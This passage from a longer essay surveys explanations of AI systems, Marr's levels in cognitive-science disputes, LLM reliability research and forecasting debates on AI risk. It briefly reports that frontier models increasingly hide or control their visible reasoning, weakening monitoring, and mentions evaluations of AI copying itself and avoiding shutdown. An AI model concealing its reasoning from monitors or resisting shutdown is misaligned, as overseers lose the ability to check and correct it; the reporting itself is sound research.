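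METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures capability and reliability on the same software tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it is expected to complete at a given success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The 50% figure was a record. The 80% figure was slightly below the 32 minutes of an earlier OpenAI model, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. Opus 4.5 was therefore more capable than its predecessors but no more reliable.

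A rough extrapolation shows how far 80% is from the reliability a hospital might want. The 80% horizon is about 10.7 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so shortening a task by that factor raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1. The last two rows of the table were calculated by assuming that each further cut by the same factor quadruples the odds again.

| Time a skilled person needs | Odds of success | Chance of success |
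|---|---|---|
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 27 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2.5 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 14 seconds | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |

Those last two rows are unreliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Newer models have also become more reliable, with the best reaching an 80% horizon of three hours by April 2026.

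An average success rate can also hide consistent differences between tasks. On tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Users could safely delegate the first group if they could identify those tasks beforehand, but otherwise they have to check all of the model's work.

### Which explanation each person needs

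In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the philosopher Carlos Zednik (2019) uses Marr's levels to ask what an explanation should contain. He argues that a system is opaque only to a particular person who lacks particular knowledge. He divides the computational level into *what* a system does and *why*. The algorithmic level covers *how* the system does it, and the implementation level covers *where*. Unlike Hamrick and Mohamed, he applies all three levels to the trained system, which he treats separately from the algorithm that trained it.

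His main example is a bank's system for assessing loans. The table applies his categories to a hospital system that predicts which patients will get worse.

| Person | Main question | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse who enters the data | What does it do? | Which measurements it needs, in what format, and what the score means |
| Patient | Why did it give me this score? | Which facts about the patient's condition raised or lowered it |
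| Regulator | Why does it give these scores in general? | Whether it relies on signs of illness or on something improper, such as place of birth |
| Engineer | How does it work, and where? | Which internal representations and steps to change, and which hardware runs them |

This is a useful correction to the demand that AI simply be "explainable". A patient would learn nothing from a list of a network's weights, and a sentence about blood pressure wouldn't help an engineer repair the network. The categories are not entirely consistent, because Zednik assigns regulators *why* questions in his main discussion but adds *how* questions in his conclusion. A regulator investigating a fatal crash would probably need answers to both.

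The framework also clarifies part of the dispute between Rudin and London. London's examples mostly concern whether to use a treatment, which a good trial can settle. Rudin's main example concerns a defendant who wants to challenge a decision, and knowing that a tool is right 90% of the time would not help the defendant show that it is wrong in their case.

But the levels can't settle the dispute. Zednik sets aside models designed to be transparent from the start, which are Rudin's preferred solution. He also assumes that people need particular knowledge to do their jobs, whereas London asks whether proof of reliability could replace it. Sorting the questions by level doesn't show how accurate an inspectable model would be, or whether a patient should accept a less accurate one in order to get reasons for its decisions.

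It also doesn't guarantee that an answer is any good. One common technique, the heatmap, highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's decision. Zednik thinks heatmaps can answer *why* questions when the highlighted area looks like something people recognise, such as a handwritten 2. But a heatmap doesn't show how the network uses that area. Rudin gives an example in which the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are almost the same for one photograph of a dog.

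### How far the tools had come by December 2026

By then, researchers could do much more than draw heatmaps. McCoy and colleagues made real progress on *how* questions by editing a language model's internal representations, but about one in ten edits failed, too many for a safety check.

On 3 December, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from fully explaining networks to safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already uses such tools to help monitor its working systems, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to serve as a main safeguard.

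Another approach is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), reported that this approach was becoming less dependable. The best models increasingly solved hard problems without visible reasoning, and they were better able to control what their reasoning showed when they were asked to. The institute found that other methods couldn't yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

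Rudin's warning about explanations that only approximate a model therefore still applies to the newest tools. A translation of a network's activity may help engineers spot problems, but they have to test the translation as well as the network. London's approach has a related problem, because the value of a test depends on whether the system behaves the same way in use as it did during testing.

### Facts, and how much risk to accept

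Much of this dispute is about facts that people could establish for each use: whether an inspectable model is as accurate, how often the system fails under local conditions, and whether its explanations help users catch mistakes. Rudin's second, weaker proposal would help with the first of these, because anyone who introduced a black box would have to report how well inspectable models do the same job. If the gap in accuracy were usually close to zero, London would have little reason to object to her rule. If it were often large, Rudin would have to argue that inspection is worth the extra errors.

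A hospital could test whether explanations help by giving some doctors a system's predictions alone and others the predictions with explanations, and including cases in which the system is wrong. If the second group caught more of the errors without rejecting more correct advice, the explanations would be useful. If those doctors only became more confident, London's warning about plausible explanations would apply.

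Facts can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Suppose that, among the same patients, one system misses 10 serious illnesses and raises 50 false alarms, while another misses 5 and raises 200. The second finds 5 more illnesses but raises 150 more false alarms, or 30 for each additional illness found. It is preferable only if missing one illness is worse than raising 30 false alarms. Two people who understand deep learning and accept all these numbers can still disagree about which system to choose.

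The people who benefit from a system may also differ from those who bear the risk. In the hospital-records case, patients suffer from missed warnings and staff from constant alarms. Rudin notes that a company can profit from a risk score while a prisoner serves extra years because of a typing error in it. A system can improve average results while making them worse for a small group, so a regulator needs to see results for each group as well as the total. Not everyone can refuse the risk, either. Hinton's patient can choose a surgeon, and a passenger can decide whether to get into a driverless car, but a road worker has no say in which cars approach.

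## Whether Marr's levels have settled arguments in cognitive science and AI research

Cognitive scientists have used Marr's levels for more than forty years, so their arguments give a longer record of what the framework can do. An especially revealing argument appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2010. One side built probabilistic models of thought and the other built neural networks, and both knew the levels well.

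### The 2010 exchange

In *Probabilistic models of cognition*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010) wanted to start at the computational level. People constantly draw conclusions that go beyond their evidence, as children do when they work out what a new word means after hearing it a few times. Probability theory describes the ideal way to do this. The learner gives each hypothesis in a set a starting probability, then uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities as evidence arrives. Researchers would identify this ideal solution first, then look for mental procedures that approximate it, and finally ask how neurons carry them out.

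In one example, people learned that horses, cows and dolphins had a certain property and judged whether all mammals were likely to have it. A model that arranged animals in a tree predicted their answers better than one that placed them as points on a flat map. Other people learned that a type of Native American artefact turned up near Houston, Durham and Orlando, and judged whether it would turn up near all major American cities. For these judgements, the map model predicted better. The probabilistic approach let researchers compare the two representations without choosing one beforehand, whereas neural network modellers committed from the start to vectors shaped by gradual learning.

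McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010), in *Letting structure emerge*, replied that hypotheses and structures may exist only in the researcher's description. An anthill can have a complex network of passages even though no ant has a plan of it. Ants move grains of dirt outside when certain gases build up in the nest, and this creates the passages as a by-product.

They gave a similar account of a mistake that babies make at eight to ten months. An experimenter repeatedly hides a toy under a lid on the baby's right, and each time the baby finds it. The experimenter then hides it under a lid on the left while the baby watches, but the baby reaches to the right again. The traditional explanation is that babies this young don't believe that objects exist independently of their own actions. McClelland and colleagues preferred a model in which the memory of earlier reaches competes with the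 sight of the new hiding place. The model correctly predicted that babies would sometimes make the error even when there was no toy, and that a change of posture could eliminate the error.

These results are strong evidence against the traditional explanation but weaker evidence against Griffiths and colleagues, because researchers who built probabilistic models hadn't explicitly studied the task, as McClelland and colleagues acknowledged.

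#### Two descriptions of one disagreement

Griffiths and colleagues thought the dispute was about whether to start at the top level or the bottom. McClelland and colleagues disagreed, saying they gave equal emphasis to function, algorithm and implementation. They said the real question was whether minds choose among structured hypotheses, such as grammars, at all. If children aren't trying to find the correct grammar, the ideal way to find one is irrelevant. Sharing Marr's levels therefore didn't get the two sides to agree on what their dispute was about.

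They also disagreed about what counted as evidence. McClelland and colleagues cited an experiment on how people learn which events predict others. People with plenty of time made inferences consistent with probability theory, while people who had to respond very quickly seemed to learn through small adjustments, much as a simple network does. The statistics were the same in both conditions, so a computational-level analysis would treat them alike. McClelland and colleagues concluded that explanations that ignore mechanism are inadequate. Griffiths and colleagues saw no conflict with their approach, since different conditions could require different mechanisms.

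McClelland and colleagues warned that the levels give a theory "an uncomfortable extra degree of freedom". Researchers can count the facts that fit a theory as support and attribute the rest to a lower level that nobody has worked out yet. McClelland and colleagues compared this to the distinction between competence and performance, which can be used the same way.

The defence of computational-level explanations still has some force. Critics had objected that brains couldn't carry out the calculations in a probabilistic model. Griffiths and colleagues answered that an ideal that looks impossible to compute may have a simple approximation, and gave the example of a multilayer neural network. Its training can be described as a search through infinitely many possible functions for the one that is most probable given the data. No brain could check them all, but backpropagation can find a good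 one by making small changes to the weights.

McClelland and colleagues had a good example on the other side. Many neural networks overwrite old knowledge when they quickly learn something that conflicts with it. Keeping memories more separate prevents this, but makes it harder to learn general patterns. McClelland and two other researchers had therefore proposed in 1995 that the brain has two memory systems, a hippocampus that learns quickly and a neocortex that learns slowly. Other ways of building a memory don't create this tradeoff, so an abstract analysis of what memory is for would give no reason to expect two systems.

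#### What moved the argument

At least one disagreement was easy to test without Marr's levels. Griffiths and colleagues suggested that a child who hears that dolphins are mammals, despite looking like fish, might immediately change many of her beliefs about them. They thought a neural network couldn't easily reorganise itself in response to a sentence. McClelland and colleagues replied that people can memorise such a fact at once but take years to reorganise their concepts. Researchers could tell children that dolphins are mammals, then ask straight away and again months later whether dolphins breathe air and feed their young on milk.

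The claim about networks now looks wrong, because a language model can use the definition of "schmister" as soon as it reads it, without any change to its weights. Griffiths and colleagues also judged that, among the approaches psychologists had considered, structured probabilistic models came closest to matching people at language, vision and reasoning. Deep learning soon overtook those models. By 2025 Griffiths was among those proposing the settlement over symbols, which uses neural networks to describe the mind's processes. That settlement is framed in terms of Marr's levels, but it came about mainly because of what networks had learned to do.

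Two letters in the same journal offered ways out of the argument. In *Theory-driven modeling or model-driven theorizing?*, Huber and Cowell (2010) advised researchers to develop a theory first and then choose a type of model. Huber had studied the idea that people discount what they have just seen so that they don't confuse it with what they are seeing now. He and his colleagues expressed this first as a probabilistic model, then as a neural network whose connections temporarily weaken with use. A third model, also probabilistic, mimicked the weakening. Comparing the models suggested that real connections between neurons may weaken because this helps the brain work out when things happened. Here the levels helped link a fact about neurons to a possible reason for it.

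In the other letter, John Kruschke wrote that both sides were right about what they emphasised, and that each faced the challenge of connecting its models to the other level. He also warned the probabilistic side that if people's behaviour matches only a poor approximation of the ideal, the approximation explains the behaviour, and the ideal doesn't determine which of the many possible approximations to use.

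### Whether a computational-level explanation can fail

In 2011 Matt Jones and Bradley Love turned this worry into a general criticism of what they called "Bayesian Fundamentalism", which explains behaviour as ideal inference and neglects the psychological mechanisms behind it. They favoured "Bayesian Enlightenment", which combines the two.

Such an explanation can escape testing. Suppose the evidence favours a hypothesis by 2 to 1, so that Bayes' rule doubles a person's odds. Someone who ends up at odds of 6 to 1 has reasoned ideally if they started at 3 to 1, and someone who ends up at 1 to 6 has reasoned ideally if they started at 1 to 12. A researcher who can choose the starting odds after seeing the answer can therefore make either person look rational. The explanation becomes testable if the researcher measures the starting odds in one task and uses them to predict behaviour in another,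 or specifies the procedure people follow and the errors it should cause.

*Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models* (Jones and Love, 2011) reported that commentators "almost uniformly" agreed that the approach needed a grounding in mechanism. That is more agreement than the 2010 exchange produced, though it is Jones and Love's own summary of their critics. Some commentators said that all Bayesian models already had such a grounding, but that they should be judged only at the computational level. Jones and Love called this contradictory, because evidence about mechanism should be able to count against a model that makes claims about mechanism.

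Griffiths and colleagues had argued a year earlier that probabilistic models make mistakes easier to correct because their assumptions are explicit. This is true of a single model, since anyone can see its prior probabilities. But making assumptions explicit doesn't stop researchers from replacing them whenever the data disagree. Marr's levels don't prevent this either, because they include no rule for when a failure at one level should count against a theory at another.

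### A chip that engineers already understood

A framework can also fail to help because researchers have no good way to answer the questions it raises. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) responds to a popular belief among neuroscientists that they mainly lacked data, and that with large enough datasets and good enough analysis they would discover how the brain processes information. But nobody could check whether an explanation of the brain found this way was correct.

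Jonas and Kording therefore applied popular neuroscience methods to a classic microprocessor. Engineers understand such a chip at every level, so the researchers could compare their results with a correct answer, and they could run any experiment they liked. According to *A dynamical perspective*, a later review of research on single cells, the methods couldn't satisfactorily explain how the chip worked.

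Suppose a transistor helps with a step of arithmetic that one game uses and another doesn't. Disabling it would stop only the first game from running, so a researcher might conclude that the transistor is specialised for that game. The observation would be accurate, but more observations of the same kind would produce a longer list of "game transistors" without revealing that the chip does arithmetic.

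The experiment shows that plentiful data and well-defined levels aren't enough for understanding a system. Its implications for Marr's framework are less clear. A supporter could say that the researchers' methods failed because they started from the hardware, and that an analyst who began by asking what the chip was for would have done better. One could test this by giving two groups of analysts the same data and telling only one group what kinds of operations the chip performs. If the informed group did no better, the methods would be the obstacle.

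Large language models present a similar puzzle because researchers seem to have an answer at each of Marr's levels, yet they can't predict many of the models' abilities from the training goal, the training data and the network's design. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models* that researchers understand the hardware these models run on, the calculations that turn input into output, and the goal developers set for training.

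Researchers lack an account of what the trained weights do. A model that can count and one that can't would both run the same series of calculations, so knowing that series doesn't explain how the first model counts. This is another reason to adopt Nishihara's suggestion to analyse the learning process and the finished system separately. Researchers have a good description of the learning process at all three levels, but only a partial one of the system it produces.

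### From the goal of predicting text to a forecast

The best evidence for Marr's levels is that the training goal does predict something about the finished system. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a model trained to predict text would do better when the right answer was probable text than when it was improbable. They expected this even on tasks such as counting, where a fixed rule determines the answer and how common the answer is should make no difference.

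The reasoning resembles the calculation with Bayes' rule. To predict what comes next, a model has to combine how well each answer fits the question with how common that answer is. Suppose a list contains 29 letters, and a model's imprecise count favours 29 over 30 by 3 to 1. If 30 is ten times as common in text as 29, the overall odds favour 30 by 10 to 3, and the model gives the wrong answer. If the list instead contains 30 letters and the count favours 30 by 3 to 1, the overall odds favour the right answer by 30 to 1.

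Ku and colleagues report that experiments on a range of models and tasks supported the forecast. GPT-4 had trouble counting 29 letters, although it could nearly always count 30. When asked to decode messages written in a simple cipher, it got 51% right if the message was a probable sentence and only 13% if it was an improbable series of words. A critic could attribute the counting result to something peculiar about round numbers, but that wouldn't explain the trouble with ciphers.

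The forecast depends on both the goal and the assumption that the model counts imprecisely, which is a claim about its procedure. If the model counted perfectly, the evidence for 29 would be overwhelming, and it wouldn't matter how common 30 was. Given imprecise counting, the computational-level analysis predicts which way the errors will go. That fits McClelland and colleagues' view that researchers should work on several levels at once.

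Their main objection to starting with the goal was that psychologists may be wrong about what the mind is trying to do. This objection is weaker for language models, because developers wrote down the training goal. Most current models have also had further training that rewards useful or correct answers, so an analysis now has to consider more than one goal.

#### What happens when models write out their reasoning

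GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one can count letters by running a short program. Reasoning models should also depend less on whether an answer is common, because a model that counts in writing can reach an improbable answer through a series of probable steps. For example, 29 is an improbable answer right after the words "count these letters" but a very probable one after "26, 27, 28".

Ku and colleagues describe evidence from another task, in which researchers asked models to choose between gambles, that written reasoning makes a large difference. A 50% chance of $100, for example, is worth $50 on average, so it beats a certain $40 for anyone who only wants the most money in the long run. Models chose the better gamble almost every time when they wrote out their reasoning, but without it they chose erratically and sometimes ignored the probabilities.

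This shows that a model's score when it answers immediately may be a poor guide to its performance when it writes out its reasoning, but not that the preference for probable answers has gone. Anyone who cites the GPT-4 figures against today's systems would have to repeat the experiment on those systems, with and without written reasoning and tools.

The original results also did not settle whether GPT-4 was a step towards general intelligence. Some researchers had seen "sparks" of it in the variety of tasks the model could do. McCoy and colleagues called the traces of its training "embers of autoregression", where autoregression means predicting each piece of text from what came before. A model can show both. The forecast was useful because it gave the two camps a fact they could both accept, but they could still disagree about its importance.

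### A toolkit for language models

Interest in the levels has grown since researchers built large models that they didn't understand. Ku and colleagues argue that psychologists have long had the same problem with people, and they use Marr's levels to organise methods that AI researchers can borrow from psychology.

| Level | How scientists study people | How they can study language models |
|---|---|---|
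| Computational | Compare behaviour with the ideal solution to a problem | Work out what the training goal should encourage, and check answers against rules such as those of probability |
| Algorithmic | Measure reaction times, errors and judgements of similarity | Look for systematic errors, judgements of similarity and hidden associations |
| Implementation | Record from neurons and intervene in their activity | Examine artificial neurons and circuits, and replace parts of a network's internal activity |

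One method at the computational level needs no access to a model's internals. The probability that an event will happen and the probability that it won't must add up to 100%. A model that puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50% has broken this rule. Another rule covers two events, A and B:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

When researchers asked GPT-4 about related events, its answers departed from such rules systematically, in ways that resembled people's answers. This gives researchers a pattern to explain at the algorithmic level and a way to study commercial models whose weights are private, though it doesn't show that the model and people make their judgements by the same process.

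Ku and colleagues support the toolkit with examples, many from their own research. The examples show that the levels can help people choose experiments and interpret the results, but they don't test Hamrick and Mohamed's stronger claim about debates. The older cases can't test it either, because nobody knows how the 2010 exchange would have gone if neither side had read Marr.

### Redrawing the levels

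Many people who adopt the levels also change them. Poggio added learning and evolution, and Zednik split the computational level into *what* and *why*. The most ambitious recent version concerns whether AI systems could be conscious. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, replace Marr's three levels with five:

- *Behavioural:* what the system does
- *Computational:* how it processes information
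- *Intrinsic causal-structural:* how its parts affect one another
- *Organismic:* how it functions as a whole organism
- *Organism–environment:* how it interacts with its surroundings

They sort the main theories of consciousness by the level each treats as critical. They then list signs to look for at each level and combine the results into one probability, with an average weighted by how much a person trusts each level.

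Two people can therefore reach very different totals from the same observations. Suppose they consider only two levels, and agree that an AI system has a 90% chance of being conscious if the computational level is the critical one, and a 1% chance if the organismic level is. Someone who gives the computational level 80% of the weight gets a total of about 72%, while someone who gives it 20% gets about 19%. More tests of the system's computation would do little to resolve their disagreement, which is about how much computation matters.

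Chandaria and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. Their illustrative assessments of current language models ranged from below 1% to about 80%, depending on how they read the evidence and weighted the levels. They warn that this range shows how sensitive the method is to assumptions, and is not an estimate of the true probability. They claim only that the framework lets theories "disagree precisely", and say it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

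Moving from three levels to five also changes what a level is for. Marr thought a full explanation needed all three of his levels, so someone who studied neurons and someone who studied goals could both be right. In the new scheme, theories compete over which level is critical for consciousness. If two researchers both say they are using "Marr's levels", one could now mean a division of labour and the other a list of rival answers. They would have to find out which each of them meant before the framework could help them.

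## Whether structured debate changes experts' minds

Two people can know the same framework and never apply it to each other's arguments. Structured debate goes further than a shared framework by giving opponents a shared task, such as forecasting the same events or designing an experiment together. Researchers have tried it on the questions of whether AI will cause a global catastrophe and how the brain produces consciousness, which divide experts at least as deeply as questions about deep learning do.

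### A tournament with rewards for persuasion

In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This was meant to avoid rewarding arguments that were persuasive but misleading.

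The two groups disagreed most about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this is puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially about a distant future in which nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

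The first of these patterns has a more innocent explanation, since someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. Bayesians can also stay far apart if they disagree about what the evidence means, like the optimist and the pessimist in the earlier calculation. The misjudgement of other people's views is harder to excuse, and resembles that of the language researchers who thought scaling had far more supporters than it did.

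#### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
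| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts, as in other reviews of AI forecasts. Both were too optimistic about green technology, especially the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and the typical participant did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends.

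Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's views about long-term risk, so neither the worried nor the unworried participants could cite their record as a reason to trust their views about 2100. But the score was a crude test because it combined AI benchmarks with hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. On the four AI results alone, the experts, who were also the more worried group, did clearly better. This is modest evidence in their favour, since the four results are closely related and anyone who expected fast progress would have done well on all of them.

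### Two months of argument about AI risk

Some readers blamed the tournament for the lack of movement in participants' views. They suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI, and that few experts knew much about machine learning. To test these objections, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents jointly design the tests or questions that bear on their disagreement. *Risk Analysis* published an article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

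The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned about it and were mostly AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended some of them. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

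The sceptics first read essays on why AI might be dangerous. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with somebody from the other side, in which the two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change one or both participants' views. Moderators ran most of the calls and stepped in when discussions on the project's forum became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

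| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Even this small movement wasn't all due to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the political reaction to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. The project had no comparison group that made forecasts without debating, so it can't show how much the same events would have moved the participants anyway.

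#### How well the two sides understood each other

At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' answers matched well. Sceptics had argued that it would be very hard to kill everyone and that the case for danger rested on theory, and the concerned participants listed both points. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants thought it would be hard to make AI systems pursue human goals and that competition would make companies careless.

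This is fairly good evidence that the two sides weren't just misunderstanding each other. But Rosenberg and colleagues judged the match themselves, without a scoring system. They also didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them, and some volunteered that it hadn't. They call the evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion, and "moderate" seems right.

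The project did show more precisely where the groups disagreed. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance at 90% and the median concerned participant at 88%. They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, that AI would cause some very bad outcome within a thousand years. But they disagreed sharply about timing. The median date by which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics.

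Sceptics and concerned participants also disagreed about where the burden of proof lay. Sceptics thought extinction would happen only if every one of many steps went wrong, while concerned participants thought humanity would survive only if every one of many steps went right. Neither group could refute the other by adding more steps to its own account.

### The arithmetic of a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and participants made forecasts on the best 33. For each crux, they estimated how likely an event was, usually by 2030, and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the event didn't happen then follows from arithmetic.

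Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance of catastrophe. They also think there is a 20% chance of some piece of good news, which would lower their estimate to 6.2%. Let x be their estimate if the good news never comes. The two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must average out at today's 25%:

25 = 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × x

x = (25 − 1.24) / 0.8 = 29.7

Someone might think a claim is 25% likely to be true, but only 6.2% likely if a certain event occurs. If they give that event a 20% probability, their estimate must rise to 29.7% if it does not occur. They have a 20% chance of lowering their estimate by 18.8 points and an 80% chance of raising it by 4.7, so the expected change is zero. Someone who expected the answer to a question to lower their estimate on average should have lowered it already.

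For the median concerned participant, learning the answer to the best crux question on the list would have been only about 5% as valuable as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

#### Why one question rarely closes a wide gap

One reason structured debate may not change experts' minds much is that someone with a very low probability estimate can't consistently expect a large increase to be likely. A sceptic who puts the probability of an outcome at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

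Answering a single question *can* close a wide gap between two people if they agree about what the answer would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine one person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely otherwise. They disagree only about the chance of such growth, which the first puts at 1% and the second at 44%. Once they know whether it happened, they will almost agree about the risk.

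The real participants also disagreed about economic growth. The median sceptic gave a 2% chance of the world economy growing by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, and the median concerned participant gave 43%. Ten of the 22 thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

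The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, which measures time horizons, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The table shows the estimates of a typical pair of opponents.

| Situation | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of the project | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
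| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If evaluators found the abilities, this pair would move further apart, because the concerned participant would react much more strongly. The gap would narrow only if evaluators didn't find them. The sceptic put the chance of a finding at 15%, and the concerned participant put it at 31.5%. A compromise of about 22% gives an average future gap of between 21 and 22 points, only about a point smaller than before. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the expected reduction at about 5%.

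The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that if one question could greatly reduce a wide disagreement, people would already disagree less. This isn't strictly true, since the imaginary pair could go on disagreeing about growth until 2030. The more convincing explanation is that the real participants were waiting for different news. For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If well-known AI safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would have lowered theirs to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't have changed theirs at all.

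#### What people say would change their minds

All these figures rely on people's predictions of their own reactions, which may be inaccurate. In one question, concerned participants estimated the chance of catastrophe if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. Their median estimate was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% when they spent about an hour on a version of the same question. Concerned participants also tended to say that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates during the project because politicians were paying more attention to AI.

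Most of the questions will have answers in 2030. Researchers could then ask the same 22 people for new estimates and compare them with what they said they would do.

### Rivals who design an experiment together

To compare two theories of consciousness, neuroscientists in the Cogitate consortium tried a different kind of adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agreed on an experiment instead of a list of forecasts. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. *Integrated information theory* links consciousness to how strongly a network influences itself as a whole. Its supporters think the relevant network is mainly towards the back of the brain.

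Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023). Leading supporters of both theories helped write it. They agreed with neutral researchers beforehand on what each theory predicted, what would count as a pass or a failure, and how to interpret each result. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data, so that nobody evaluated their own theory.

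*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) reported the results. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 participants as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They used three recording methods, including electrodes inside the brains of 34 patients. They refined their analysis on a third of the data and then tested it on the rest.

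| Theory | Prediction that did well | Prediction that did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Activity at the back of the brain lasts as long as the picture | Areas at the back of the brain stay synchronised with one another |
| Global workspace | The prefrontal cortex briefly carries information about what the person sees | A second burst of prefrontal activity occurs when the picture disappears |

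The workspace theory had another problem. Activity in the prefrontal cortex showed whether someone was looking at a face or an object, but mostly not which way the face was turned, although people are conscious of both.

According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), the consortium declined to name a winner, and supporters of the workspace theory published their own reading of the same data. Ferrante and colleagues had anticipated this possibility. They tested each theory's claim about where in the brain consciousness is located, because its mathematical or computational core was hard to test. Supporters can therefore abandon the claim about location and keep the core. McClelland and colleagues had complained about the same freedom in theories based on Marr's levels.

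The argument has continued, but with more experiments. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test both theories in mice and non-human primates. The team again includes prominent supporters of each theory.

Cogitate shows that researchers who strongly disagree can agree on a test and accept its data, which hasn't happened in most disputes about deep learning. It doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind, because the researchers measured brain activity and didn't measure their colleagues' beliefs.

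A test can also be fair without being very informative. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025), which reports on part of another adversarial collaboration, points out that theories may try to explain different things. An experiment for which every theory makes a prediction may then test only a minor claim of some theories. Supporters of those theories have to add assumptions to make any prediction, and they lose little confidence when it fails.

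#### What the adversaries said afterwards

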